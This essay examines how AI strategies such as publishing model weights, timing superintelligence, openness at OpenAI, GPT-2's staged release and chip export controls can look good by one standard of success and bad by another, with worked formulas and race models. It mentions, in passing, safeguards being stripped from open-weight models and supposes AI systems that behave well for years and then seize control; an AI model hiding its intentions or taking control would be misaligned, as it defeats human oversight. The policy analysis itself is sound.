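# AI strategies that help by one standard of success and harm by another

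## What it means for a strategy to change sign

When a developer publishes the weights of a capable AI model (the learned numbers that make it work), anyone can download and run it, so the few companies that had such models lose their monopoly. Criminals can also download it and remove the safeguards that would have kept it from helping them.

Someone whose greatest fear is that a few companies or governments will use AI to dominate everyone else has reason to welcome the publication, while someone who mainly wants to prevent deaths in the next few years has reason to oppose it. They may agree on all its consequences and still disagree about whether it is good, because they hold different success criteria, or standards for judging whether the arrival of advanced AI has gone well. A strategy has a positive sign if its net effect is good by a given criterion and a negative sign if its net effect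 is bad, so the same strategy can be positive by one criterion and negative by another.

Supporters and critics have disagreed in this way about publishing model weights, concentrating computing power in a few hands, speeding up allied laboratories, enforcing limits on AI by international agreement, and building controls into AI chips. Some of these disagreements are about values, and others are about what the strategy would do. For instance, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrating AI nor spreading it is "automatically safe", since the results depend on accountability, institutional limits and who holds authority in practice. This is a factual claim that matters to people with very different values.

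### Models, weights and compute

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. The strengths of the connections are called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them repeatedly as the program processes large amounts of data. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Users of a closed model send their requests to the developer's computers, where the company can watch for abuse and cut people off. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this control. The governance organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which calls release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close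 it again.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models, mostly specialised chips in large data centres. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can pay that, which is why governments can intervene through compute and why publishing the finished weights changes so much. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so it stops being one when better models appear, even though its weights stay the same.

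### Six standards of success

Six criteria account for most of the disagreement. Each of them conflicts with at least one other on some imaginable outcome.

- Survival criterion: success means that AI neither kills humanity nor permanently disempowers it. Imagine that a small group uses AI to seize power over a state (an AI-enabled coup), extends its rule to the whole world and keeps it for centuries. People are alive and people are in charge, so by this standard things went well. By the liberty criterion they went about as badly as they could.
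- Liberty criterion: success means that no person, company or state gains lasting unchecked power through AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the failure: persuasion, surveillance and autonomous weapons let a small group lock in its control over society, perhaps for good. Now suppose that power stays dispersed among thousands of groups with strong AI, and one of them releases an engineered virus that kills millions. The liberty criterion is satisfied and the near-term harm criterion is not.
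- Flourishing criterion: success means that the future is very good, and not merely that people survive. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, imagines a "common-sense utopia", a society like the present one without its worst flaws and with plenty of what people now want. It passes on survival, yet MacAskill thinks it might be worth only a small fraction of the best futures people could feasibly reach.
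- Fairness criterion: success means that people and countries share the benefits, the burdens and the say over AI justly. A world could become safe and rich through AI while a handful of countries took most of the gains and made all the decisions. The present starting point is lopsided: according to Bengio and colleagues, more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.
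- Suffering criterion: success means above all avoiding outcomes with vast amounts of suffering. If humanity died out painlessly and nothing capable of suffering came after it, this criterion in its narrowest form would be met. The survival criterion would register a total loss.
- Near-term harm criterion: success means few deaths and injuries from AI in the coming years. AI systems might behave well for fifteen years, hurt almost nobody, and then carry out an AI takeover, gaining control that humans cannot take back. The fifteen years would count as a success by this criterion and the whole story as a failure by the survival criterion.

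Hardly anyone judges a strategy by only one of these criteria. Read literally, the liberty criterion doesn't count an AI takeover as a failure, since no person, company or state ends up in control, but few defenders of liberty would accept a takeover. Lists of what to avoid tend to mix the criteria. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) assesses strategies by four dangers: loss of control to AI, misuse, war between great powers, and lock-in of harmful conditions such as a stable global dictatorship. The survival criterion covers the first danger and the liberty criterion covers much of the last. Anyone using the list still has to decide how much weight to give each danger.

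### Scoring a strategy

That decision can be written as numbers. A criterion gives every possible outcome a weight, which is positive for good outcomes, negative for bad ones and zero for those the criterion ignores. (These weights have nothing to do with the weights inside a model.) A strategy makes some outcomes more likely and others less. Its value under the criterion is the sum, over all outcomes, of the weight of the outcome times the change in its probability:

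V = w₁ × Δp₁ + w₂ × Δp₂ + … + wₙ × Δpₙ

Here w₁ is the weight of the first outcome, Δp₁ is the change the strategy makes to its probability, and so on for the other outcomes. The sign of the strategy is the sign of V.

Suppose a strategy cuts the chance of AI takeover by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of lasting authoritarian rule by 1 point. Takeover has a weight of −1. If success means survival alone, authoritarian rule has a weight of 0, and the strategy's value is V = (−1 × −2) + (0 × 1) = +2. If authoritarian rule instead has three times the weight of takeover, V = (−1 × −2) + (−3 × 1) = −1. The strategy has gone from good to bad, although the forecasts are the same. This is a criterion reversal, a change of sign that results from changing only the success criterion.

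If r is the ratio of the weight on authoritarian rule to the weight on takeover, then V = 2 − r, which changes sign at r = 2. Anyone who thinks lasting authoritarian rule is less than twice as bad as takeover should support the strategy, and anyone who thinks it is more than twice as bad should oppose it. More generally, the break-even ratio is the reduction in the one danger divided by the increase in the other. People can therefore reach a verdict without exact weights, as long as they know which side of the break-even ratio they are on.

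Published opinions differ on whether the ratio is above or below 1. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats loss of control as likely to end in human extinction, which suggests a ratio well below 1. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, argues that a world takeover by a person or small group would plausibly be worse than one by AI. He expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better, on average, than a randomly selected human would. Davidson presents this as a rough research note and is not confident in it. His view implies a ratio above 1, though not necessarily as high as 2.

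A similar formula covers the flourishing criterion. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, a supplement to MacAskill's essays, approximates the expected value of the future as S × F. S is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F is how good the future will be if that loss is avoided, as a share of the best feasible future. MacAskill illustrates it with S at 80% and F at 10%, which he describes as close to his own views. Removing all risk to survival would then add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Raising F to its maximum would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, 36 times as much.

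MacAskill's numbers make reversals under this criterion very easy. Suppose a strategy raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%. If it also lowers the quality of the surviving future from 10% to about 9.76% of the best feasible one, the two effects cancel. Any larger drop makes the strategy harmful, although it is still a clear success by the survival criterion. *Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely*, a LessWrong post, describes a shortcut that hides this possibility. People often reason that the future is hugely valuable if humanity survives and nearly worthless if it does not, so they value an intervention roughly by how much it raises the chance of survival. This ignores the intervention's effect on how good the surviving future is. The post adds that acting on the shortcut will not lead anyone badly wrong. On MacAskill's numbers that looks too optimistic, at least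 for strategies that shape who holds power afterwards.

It is unclear how far to trust the numbers. MacAskill considers tractability (how much anyone can do about F) the strongest argument against his view. He claims only that work on flourishing belongs in the same range of priority as work on survival.

### When the facts change and the values do not

A strategy can also change sign when the criterion stays fixed but beliefs about the strategy's effects change. This is a factual reversal. For example, if takeover and authoritarian rule have equal weight and the invented strategy reduces takeover by 2 points, then V = 2 − 1 = +1. If better evidence puts the reduction at only 0.5 points, then V = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

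| Weight on authoritarian rule, relative to takeover | Value if takeover risk falls by 2 points | Value if takeover risk falls by 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (survival alone) | +2 | +0.5 |
| 1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 3 | −1 | −2.5 |

The rows of this table are standards of success, and the columns are forecasts. In the top row, the sign is positive whichever forecast is right, so someone who cares only about survival doesn't need to know whether the reduction is 2 points or 0.5. Someone who weights the dangers equally does need to know, because the sign then depends on the forecast.

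A strategy that makes every bad outcome on the list less likely cannot change sign in this way, because no choice of weights on those outcomes can make its value negative. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, use the term "uniform improvements" for measures that cut the risk of AI takeover without adding to the risk of catastrophic misuse by people, or the reverse. Their candidates include slowing the race between developers and requiring outside risk assessments before deployment. They contrast these with current techniques for making AI do what its operators want, which plausibly lower the risk of takeover and raise the risk of misuse. They write that whether such techniques are still worth using depends on the size of the two changes, which is the break-even calculation again. But a list of outcomes can leave something out, and a measure that reduces both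 of these risks may still do badly on fairness.

A strategy's effects also vary with how far people take it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a case for steering AI through control of computing power but warns about pushing such control to extremes. The paper calls it a "double-edged sword" that can promote safety but can also infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. In an invented example, a light reporting rule might cut takeover risk by 1 point and add 0.2 points of authoritarian risk, for a value of +0.8 at equal weights. A harsh licensing regime might cut takeover risk by 2 points and add 3 points of authoritarian risk, for a value of −1. One person can consistently support the light version and oppose the harsh one, so it would be a mistake to present those two opinions as a change of heart.

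A strategy can become harmful through small steps. Bengio and colleagues point out that each new open-weight release may add an acceptable amount of risk while a series of releases adds a substantial amount.

The effect of publishing a model's weights can also change sign over time. For models "not capable enough to be dangerous", Bengio and colleagues judge that the benefits of publishing may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. The capability level at which publication becomes harmful therefore depends partly on the models and partly on how people weigh benefits against risks. Publication can also go from harmful to beneficial as time passes, because what matters is marginal risk, the extra danger that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A model that would have been reckless to publish one year may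 add very little danger the next, if equally capable ones are by then available to everybody.

### The test for a criterion reversal

A strategy undergoes a criterion reversal if its sign changes when only the criterion changes and the facts stay fixed. If the sign changes only when someone also revises a forecast, a dose or a date, the dispute is of a different kind.

The opening case passes the test. If publishing a model's weights weakens a monopoly by some amount and increases criminal misuse by some other amount, the strategy is good judged purely by liberty and bad judged purely by near-term harm. But much of the argument about open weights is about what their effects will be. Tse and colleagues list among the benefits that defenders can run such models on their own machines to find software vulnerabilities and respond to attacks. They list among the risks that attackers can remove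 the safeguards and work where the developer cannot see them. Someone who believes defenders gain more and someone who believes attackers gain more can both be judging by near-term harm alone. Their disagreement fails the test because only their forecasts differ.

A weight can also contain a hidden forecast. Davidson's view that human takeover may be worse than AI takeover is based on a prediction about how AI systems would behave once in power. Someone who shared all his values but expected AI systems to be callous would choose a different ratio of weights. Splitting "AI takeover" into takeover by systems that treat people decently and takeover by systems that do not fixes this, because the disagreement then appears in the probabilities instead of the weights.

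Many of the reversals that people quote in debates about AI probably fail the test. The best evidence is indirect and comes from Koçak, Puranam and Truong's *Why They Disagree* (2025, revised September 2026). They used a group of language models to extract the reasoning of guests on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. For existential risk, the danger that AI destroys or permanently cripples humanity, the models compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments from different speakers and found 7,526 pairs that really conflicted. They then looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if all the others were resolved. About 40% of these were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, 19% were about present facts, and only 11% were about values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are at opposite ends of the debate, but both regard human extinction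 as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether the world could recover from a failure.

Speakers often leave their values unstated, so a method that reads transcripts could undercount them. Koçak and colleagues had the models reconstruct missing premises, and 42.5% of the value premises in their data came from that reconstruction. As a check by a different method, they cite the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, which describes a project with 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the danger. Koçak and colleagues report that months of discussion produced little agreement, and that these disputes also rested on causal models and forecasts.

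The method can find a clash of values where one exists. Eugenia Kuyda, who favours AI companions, had measured reductions in loneliness from their use. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman accepted her findings but doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was the good she took it to be. They reached opposite verdicts from the same facts, as in a criterion reversal.

The 11% figure does not apply directly to disputes about strategy. Podcast guests arguing over whether AI might kill everyone have little room to differ on values, since nearly all of them count that as a disaster. A strategy that lowers the chance of takeover but raises the chance of dictatorship makes people choose between two disasters, so the weight they give each one matters more.

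## Speed and openness, 2003 to 2019

One of the first clear cases of a strategy that helps by one standard and harms by another was about speed. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asked what humanity loses for each year it delays the technology needed to settle other stars. He was writing about technology in general and applied the argument to AI later.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

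Bostrom first estimated how many lives delay prevents. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers powered by the stars could simulate human minds, the figure would be about 10²⁹ per second. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being and doesn't mind when it occurs, therefore seems to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

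Bostrom answers that the same person should care far more about safety than about speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause lasts years or decades. If the usable period is a billion years, a one-year delay wastes about a billionth of it. Adding one percentage point of existential risk (here from any cause, not only AI) is equivalent to losing a hundredth of it, or ten million years. By this standard, speeding things up by a year is a mistake if it adds more than one in a billion to the risk.

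Bostrom then considered a "person-affecting" version of utilitarianism, which is concerned only with people who exist now or will exist, and under which it is no loss if possible people are never born. On this view, extinction is bad because it would shorten existing lives by about 40 years on average. He judged that loss to be in the same range as those from world poverty, hunger and disease.

For a person-affecting utilitarian, speed matters because some people now alive might live to enjoy the new technology. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%, given how badly people have forecast technology in the past. Those who do live to see it might have enormously long and good lives, so even a small chance counts for a lot. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to balance the risk that people die of old age first against the risk that a catastrophe kills everyone,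 while a total utilitarian should always choose safety.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) extended this comparison to AI that greatly outperforms humans at almost everything. Its chapter on strategy compares the person-affecting standard with an "impersonal" one, under which all future people count equally and adding new people has value. The danger in creating superintelligence comes mostly from a single transition and depends on how well people have prepared, whereas dangers such as asteroids and wars accumulate for as long as the world is exposed to them. Slower progress in AI is attractive by the impersonal standard because it leaves more time to learn how to control such a system. By the person-affecting standard, faster progress is attractive because nearly everyone now alive will otherwise die within a century, and superintelligence might prevent that.

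None of the six criteria set out earlier quite captures the person-affecting standard. The near-term harm criterion comes closest, but it counts only deaths that AI causes, not those it might have prevented.

### Launch dates for people now alive

More than two decades after his first paper, Bostrom quantified the person-affecting side of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compared superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day without it.

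His simplest model has three assumptions. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left to live. After a successful launch, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone immediately. If x is the chance of failure, launching now gives people more expected years than never launching when

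(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on how much superintelligence extends people's lives. If people gained only 20 extra years, the threshold would fall to 33%.

But few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom's model of when to launch it is more useful. In each year of waiting, about 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes. Suppose safety research also cuts the chance of a failed launch by 10% of its current value each year. When the risk is 19%, another year of research lowers it by about 2 percentage points. But the year's deaths lower the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch by about 2 points, because the 2.5% who die would have had an 81% chance of one. The best time to launch is therefore when the risk has fallen to about 19%. That means waiting 8 months if the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4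 years if it starts at 50%.

Bostrom found that both very fast and very slow safety research favour an early launch. Fast research finishes most of the work quickly, and when research is slow, waiting reduces the risk only a little. The best wait is longest when research moves at an intermediate speed and the initial risk is very high. A reader who recalculated his table found a mistake in that region. For an initial risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the best wait is about 31 years, not the 14.3 given in the table.

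The table below uses the same assumptions and the survival criterion to compare launching now with waiting ten years, if research cuts the risk by 10% a year.

| Risk of failure if launched now | Expected years of life, launching now | Expected years of life, waiting | Chance humanity survives, launching now | Chance humanity survives, waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,330 | 1,080 | 95% | 98% |
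| 20% | 1,120 | 1,023 | 80% | 93% |
| 50% | 700 | 909 | 50% | 83% |

In the first two rows, launching now is better for people alive today but worse for the survival of humanity. Both verdicts use the same forecast, so this is a criterion reversal. In the last row, waiting is better by both standards. A person-affecting utilitarian who raised their estimate of the risk from 20% to 50% would switch from favoring launching now to opposing it, which is a factual reversal.

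The two standards give different launch times because they include different risks of waiting. Individuals die at a rate of 2.5% a year, but new people replace them, so those deaths don't threaten humanity's survival. The survival criterion includes only the chance that something else destroys humanity during the wait. If that chance were 0.1% a year (an invented figure), it would be best to launch once the risk from launching had fallen to about 1%. Starting from 20%, that means waiting about 29 years instead of 8 months.

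Bostrom then varied the assumptions. With a 50% risk that never improves, it is best to launch immediately if future years are not discounted, but never to launch if people discount them at 3% a year. The best launch date moves earlier if life after a successful launch is much better than life now, and later if people value the thousandth extra year less than the tenth.

He also separated building a system from deploying it, on the theory that safety research goes fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In one scenario, the system is five years away and research cuts the risk by 5% a year until it exists. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year. With an initial risk of 20%, the best plan for living people, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to skip the five years if possible and then delay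 deployment for 1.3 years.

In that scenario the pause cuts the risk from 20% to a little over 10%. Going through the five years as well would have cut it to about 8%. The late pause is therefore good by both standards, while the early hurry is good only by the person-affecting one, at least if nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime.

Even among people now alive, the best launch date varies. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a later one. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, as some versions of the fairness criterion would, Bostrom expects the best date to move earlier. The view that a person who has lived about seventy years has already had a full life would move it later, but he rejects that view for a world in which medicine could restore the old to health.

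### Replies to the 2026 paper

Bostrom says his models don't support any particular policy. He leaves the impersonal standard for later work and lists many ways a pause could backfire, for example by exempting the military or by requiring a strong control apparatus to enforce it. His main claim is that building superintelligence reasonably soon raises the life expectancy of people now alive. He calls this "clear" on his website but only "plausible" in the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong.

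In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström finds the disclaimers in Bostrom's paper unsatisfactory and calls its position accelerationist. Häggström has written on AI risk for years and counts Bostrom among his main influences. He thinks that an author who publishes the person-affecting half first, and perhaps never publishes the other half, remains responsible for how policymakers use it. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and he thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a gamble.

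Consent would matter less if the model captured what people want, but it includes little besides the length and quality of their own lives. Living people may also want humanity to continue after them. Several LessWrong commenters made this point, and one argued that almost any politician would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive stayed happy until death. Another replied that people act as if they care little about distant generations. Birth rates are falling, and Schubert and colleagues found that participants, when asked plainly, didn't regard human extinction as uniquely bad.

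This is a factual dispute about people's preferences. If living people care strongly about humanity's future, a standard based on their preferences will often agree with the survival criterion, and the reversal will shrink or disappear. Bostrom replied that he doesn't regard the person-affecting stance as correct on its own, but thinks it is worth working out as one component of a more plausible view.

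Giving future people a little weight changes the model's results a lot. One commenter rebuilt the model and supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. With an initial risk of 20% falling by 10% a year, the recommended launch moved from 8 months away to 11 years away. By the model's formula, the risk at launch then drops from about 19% to about 6%. The people making the sacrifice would still expect to live about 1,000 years. With a sacrifice of 50%, the recommended delay was at least 28 years in every scenario in Bostrom's basic table. This is probably the most damaging reply, since almost everyone gives future people some weight.

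Another commenter pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, the simplest model gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Few people would accept the second. Bostrom answered that the 97% figure is only the level of risk below which life expectancy rises, and that the simplest model leaves out how benefits and losses fall on different people. That defence is fair, but it means nobody should quote the figure as an acceptable level of risk.

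Two further objections concern possibilities that the model covers only in part. A failed launch might lead to something worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. The model counts failure as zero years of life, but anyone who judges by the suffering criterion would give this outcome great weight. Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom tested this and found that the best pause lengthens if death rates fall before launch. In one scenario with a 50% risk, the pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a lower discount rate. One commenter complained that he gave no probability for such a medical breakthrough, although it may be the most reasonable alternative to building superintelligence quickly.

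### OpenAI's case for openness

Openness affects who has a technology as well as how soon it arrives, so it is harder to tell whether openness helps or harms than whether speed does. OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. In its founding announcement, it encouraged researchers to publish papers and code, promised to share any patents, and said that AI should extend the will of individuals and that as many people as possible should have it. In interviews at the time, Musk and Altman argued that if everyone had AI, no small group could use it to dominate the rest.

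This argument appeals to the liberty criterion, but it includes a forecast. Musk and Altman expected the many people with good intentions to use their AI to contain the few with bad intentions. Scott Alexander, who then wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, doubted this in his essay *Should AI Be Open?* He feared that published designs would give careless or malicious builders the same start as careful ones. If AI then went quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, other people's systems might have no chance to balance the first one to get there.

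The essay reached OpenAI's founders. In a January 2016 email, which the company released in 2024, co-founder Ilya Sutskever accepted that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware build an unsafe system. He proposed that OpenAI become less open as it got closer to powerful AI, and share the benefits without necessarily sharing the science. On this view, openness helps when systems are weak and harms when they are strong, so a person could support it early and oppose it later because the facts had changed, without any change in values.

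In a footnote to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), Alexander explains that he and other early critics did not yet know about compute, training or scaling (the way models improve as developers use more data and computing power). They had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could simply leak, which would have let anyone with an open model be a frontier laboratory. Instead, people who download a model can use it but can't push the frontier forward.

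Alexander once opposed open weights and now calls himself neutral about them. He still worries about superintelligence but has revised his estimate of what a release gives away, so his view of the facts changed, not his criterion. Sutskever's 2016 email had already mentioned hardware as a condition of the danger.

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguishes between developers' openness about their science, source code, data, safety methods, capabilities and goals. He thought more openness would mostly do good in the short term, largely because more people could use existing technology.

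The long-term effects of openness depend on what is shared. Publishing safety methods helps every developer avoid accidents, and publishing goals lets outsiders judge what a project is for, so Bostrom thought both were plausibly good for present and future people. Sharing code and science speeds up AI but narrows the leading developer's advantage over its rivals, which could leave it unable to take any precaution that would slow it down. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive might accept that risk to get AI sooner, while someone who counts all future people has much more reason to reject it.

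This has the form of a criterion reversal, but it is less secure than the one about speed. In his 2026 work, Bostrom recommends a pause after developers have built a powerful system, even for the sake of people now alive. He thinks one relatively attractive way to pause is for the leader to use its head start for safety work until a competitor catches up. If open code removes that head start, openness could be harmful by the person-affecting standard as well. Whether it is depends on the facts about how many years openness saves and how much the lost pause would have improved safety.

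### GPT-2's staged release

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI adopted something close to Bostrom's distinction. It expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. In February 2019 it applied this to GPT-2, a language model that continued text more fluently than earlier systems. OpenAI announced the model but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk.

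OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in stages. The smallest version, with about 124 million parameters, came out with the announcement, and versions of about 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August. The full version, with about 1.5 billion, came out in November. Between stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers to study how convincing the model's text was and how well software could detect it. By November the company reported no strong evidence of misuse, although researchers had shown that people could adapt the model to write extremist propaganda.

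OpenAI's delay also showed how little control one developer had over when a model like GPT-2 spread. In August 2019, before OpenAI published the full model, two Brown University graduates released their own copy, which they had trained from public descriptions at an estimated cost of about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI's staged release had delayed the spread by at most about six months. The graduates could copy GPT-2 because it was cheap to train. Frontier models now cost far too much for two graduates to copy, so their developers have more control over when the models spread.

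The absence of observed misuse doesn't settle who was right, partly because covert misuse of generated text is hard to detect. OpenAI's critics could say that the fear had been exaggerated, and OpenAI could say that the staged release had given others time to prepare. Both sides were judging mainly by near-term harm and disagreed about how much harm the model would do and whether a delay would reduce it, so their dispute fails the test for a criterion reversal. The liberty criterion, on which OpenAI had based its case for openness, played little part because GPT-2 was too weak to give anyone much power over others.

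## Helping allied developers and holding back rivals, 2022 to 2026

A frontier model takes so much compute that a country short of advanced chips struggles to build one. The United States and its allies dominate the supply of those chips and of the machines that make them, so they can slow a rival's AI without slowing their own. The United States began doing this to China in October 2022.

Supporters of the strategy usually appeal to the liberty criterion because they want democracies to have the most powerful AI. Many also appeal to the survival criterion because they expect a comfortable lead to give developers time to make AI safe, a forecast that critics dispute.

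### Chips, supply and secrets

Governments use export controls to deny chips to rivals, but the early controls had a loophole. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained it in an early 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk. The 2022 rule limited a combination of a chip's computing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with the H800, which stayed within the limit by exchanging data more slowly. Chinese companies bought H800s until the United States closed the loophole in 2023, and engineers found ways to train models despite the slower data exchange. The H20, a chip unsuitable for training but good for running finished models, was still legal. Amodei wanted the United States to ban it too, because developers increasingly run models as part of training them.

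Nvidia objected that every chip it cannot sell in China creates demand for its Chinese competitor Huawei. Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years. He thought this mattered little because he expected the critical period for AI to fall between 2026 and 2030. If powerful AI arrives much later than that, Nvidia's objection becomes considerably stronger.

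Helping friendly laboratories means getting them chips, electricity and data centres sooner. The GAIN AI Act, a bill by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would have let US companies buy AI chips before Nvidia could export them. Maggie Eastland reports that Nvidia led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that kept the bill out of the 2025 defence package.

Allied developers also need protection against theft and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch, so a country can use it to get around a shortage of chips.

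### How a lead buys time and how it feeds a race

In the same interview, Amodei said that if the United States and China were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead unless very strong evidence of danger appeared. A country with a two-year lead, he said, could spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. It could gain that lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, but speeding up would leave it less time to be careful. He therefore preferred export controls, although he admitted that the plan might prove futile.

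The opposite worry is that trying to stay ahead makes everyone less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of it. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's level of safety matters. The model has four quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
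- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest c − s wins, where c is its capability and s is its level of safety precautions, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster.

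Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. In return, it makes its own victory more dangerous. It has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, so this costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to 1 or more, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e × n). Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability and when they know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 1:

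| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity and more teams make disaster more likely throughout this table. Knowledge makes it more likely too, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. (When skill matters more and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.)

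The case in which everyone knows all the capabilities comes closest to Amodei's argument. Suppose the leading team is ahead of the second by Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win would be worth s × (1 − e). Overtaking pays only if s × e is greater than Δ, so the leader can safely choose

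s = Δ / e

or complete safety if that is more than 1. A lead therefore does buy safety in this model, as Amodei said. But enmity uses it up. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.8. If export controls increase the lead to 0.6 but the hostility they cause raises enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.6, and the chance of disaster doubles from 20% to 40%. Holding a rival back makes the race safer only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than the enmity does. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, sharing technology and merging teams, which is close to the opposite of denial.

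In this model, enmity measures how bad a team thinks a rival's victory would be, so it is partly a value judgement. A team that fears authoritarian victory as much as extinction has an enmity of 1. People who care a great deal about liberty can therefore make the race more dangerous, judged by the chance of survival, even though they fear extinction as much as anyone.

Armstrong and colleagues mention refinements their simple model leaves out, such as unequal enmity and a race that unfolds over time. The model also leaves out copying, which matters more for this strategy. It treats each team's capability as independent of the others', but real laboratories learn from whoever is ahead. When allied developers speed up, their rivals speed up too, so the lead grows by less than the allies' own gain.

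### From the chip rules to a ranking of dangers

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, that American laboratories should guard their secrets far better, and that a healthy lead would give the United States time to work on safety. That October, Amodei named the strategy an "entente" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and block adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it.

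In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranked the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he feared, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. He feared that AI could remove a limit on repression, since dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders and some people refuse.

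Amodei also wasn't sure that nuclear weapons would deter a country from using AI for conquest, because powerful AI might find ways to locate submarines or disable early-warning satellites. He thought other countries would need AI of comparable strength to develop defences against drones, hacking and propaganda. And since each generation of AI can help to build the next, a country that gets ahead might stay ahead.

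A balance of power wouldn't satisfy Amodei either, because each power could still repress its own people. By the liberty criterion, this is a serious problem for any strategy that relies on balance alone. It is also a problem for the entente, which can prevent conquest by China but has much less effect on repression inside China. Amodei thought a dominant coalition could at least limit the abuses.

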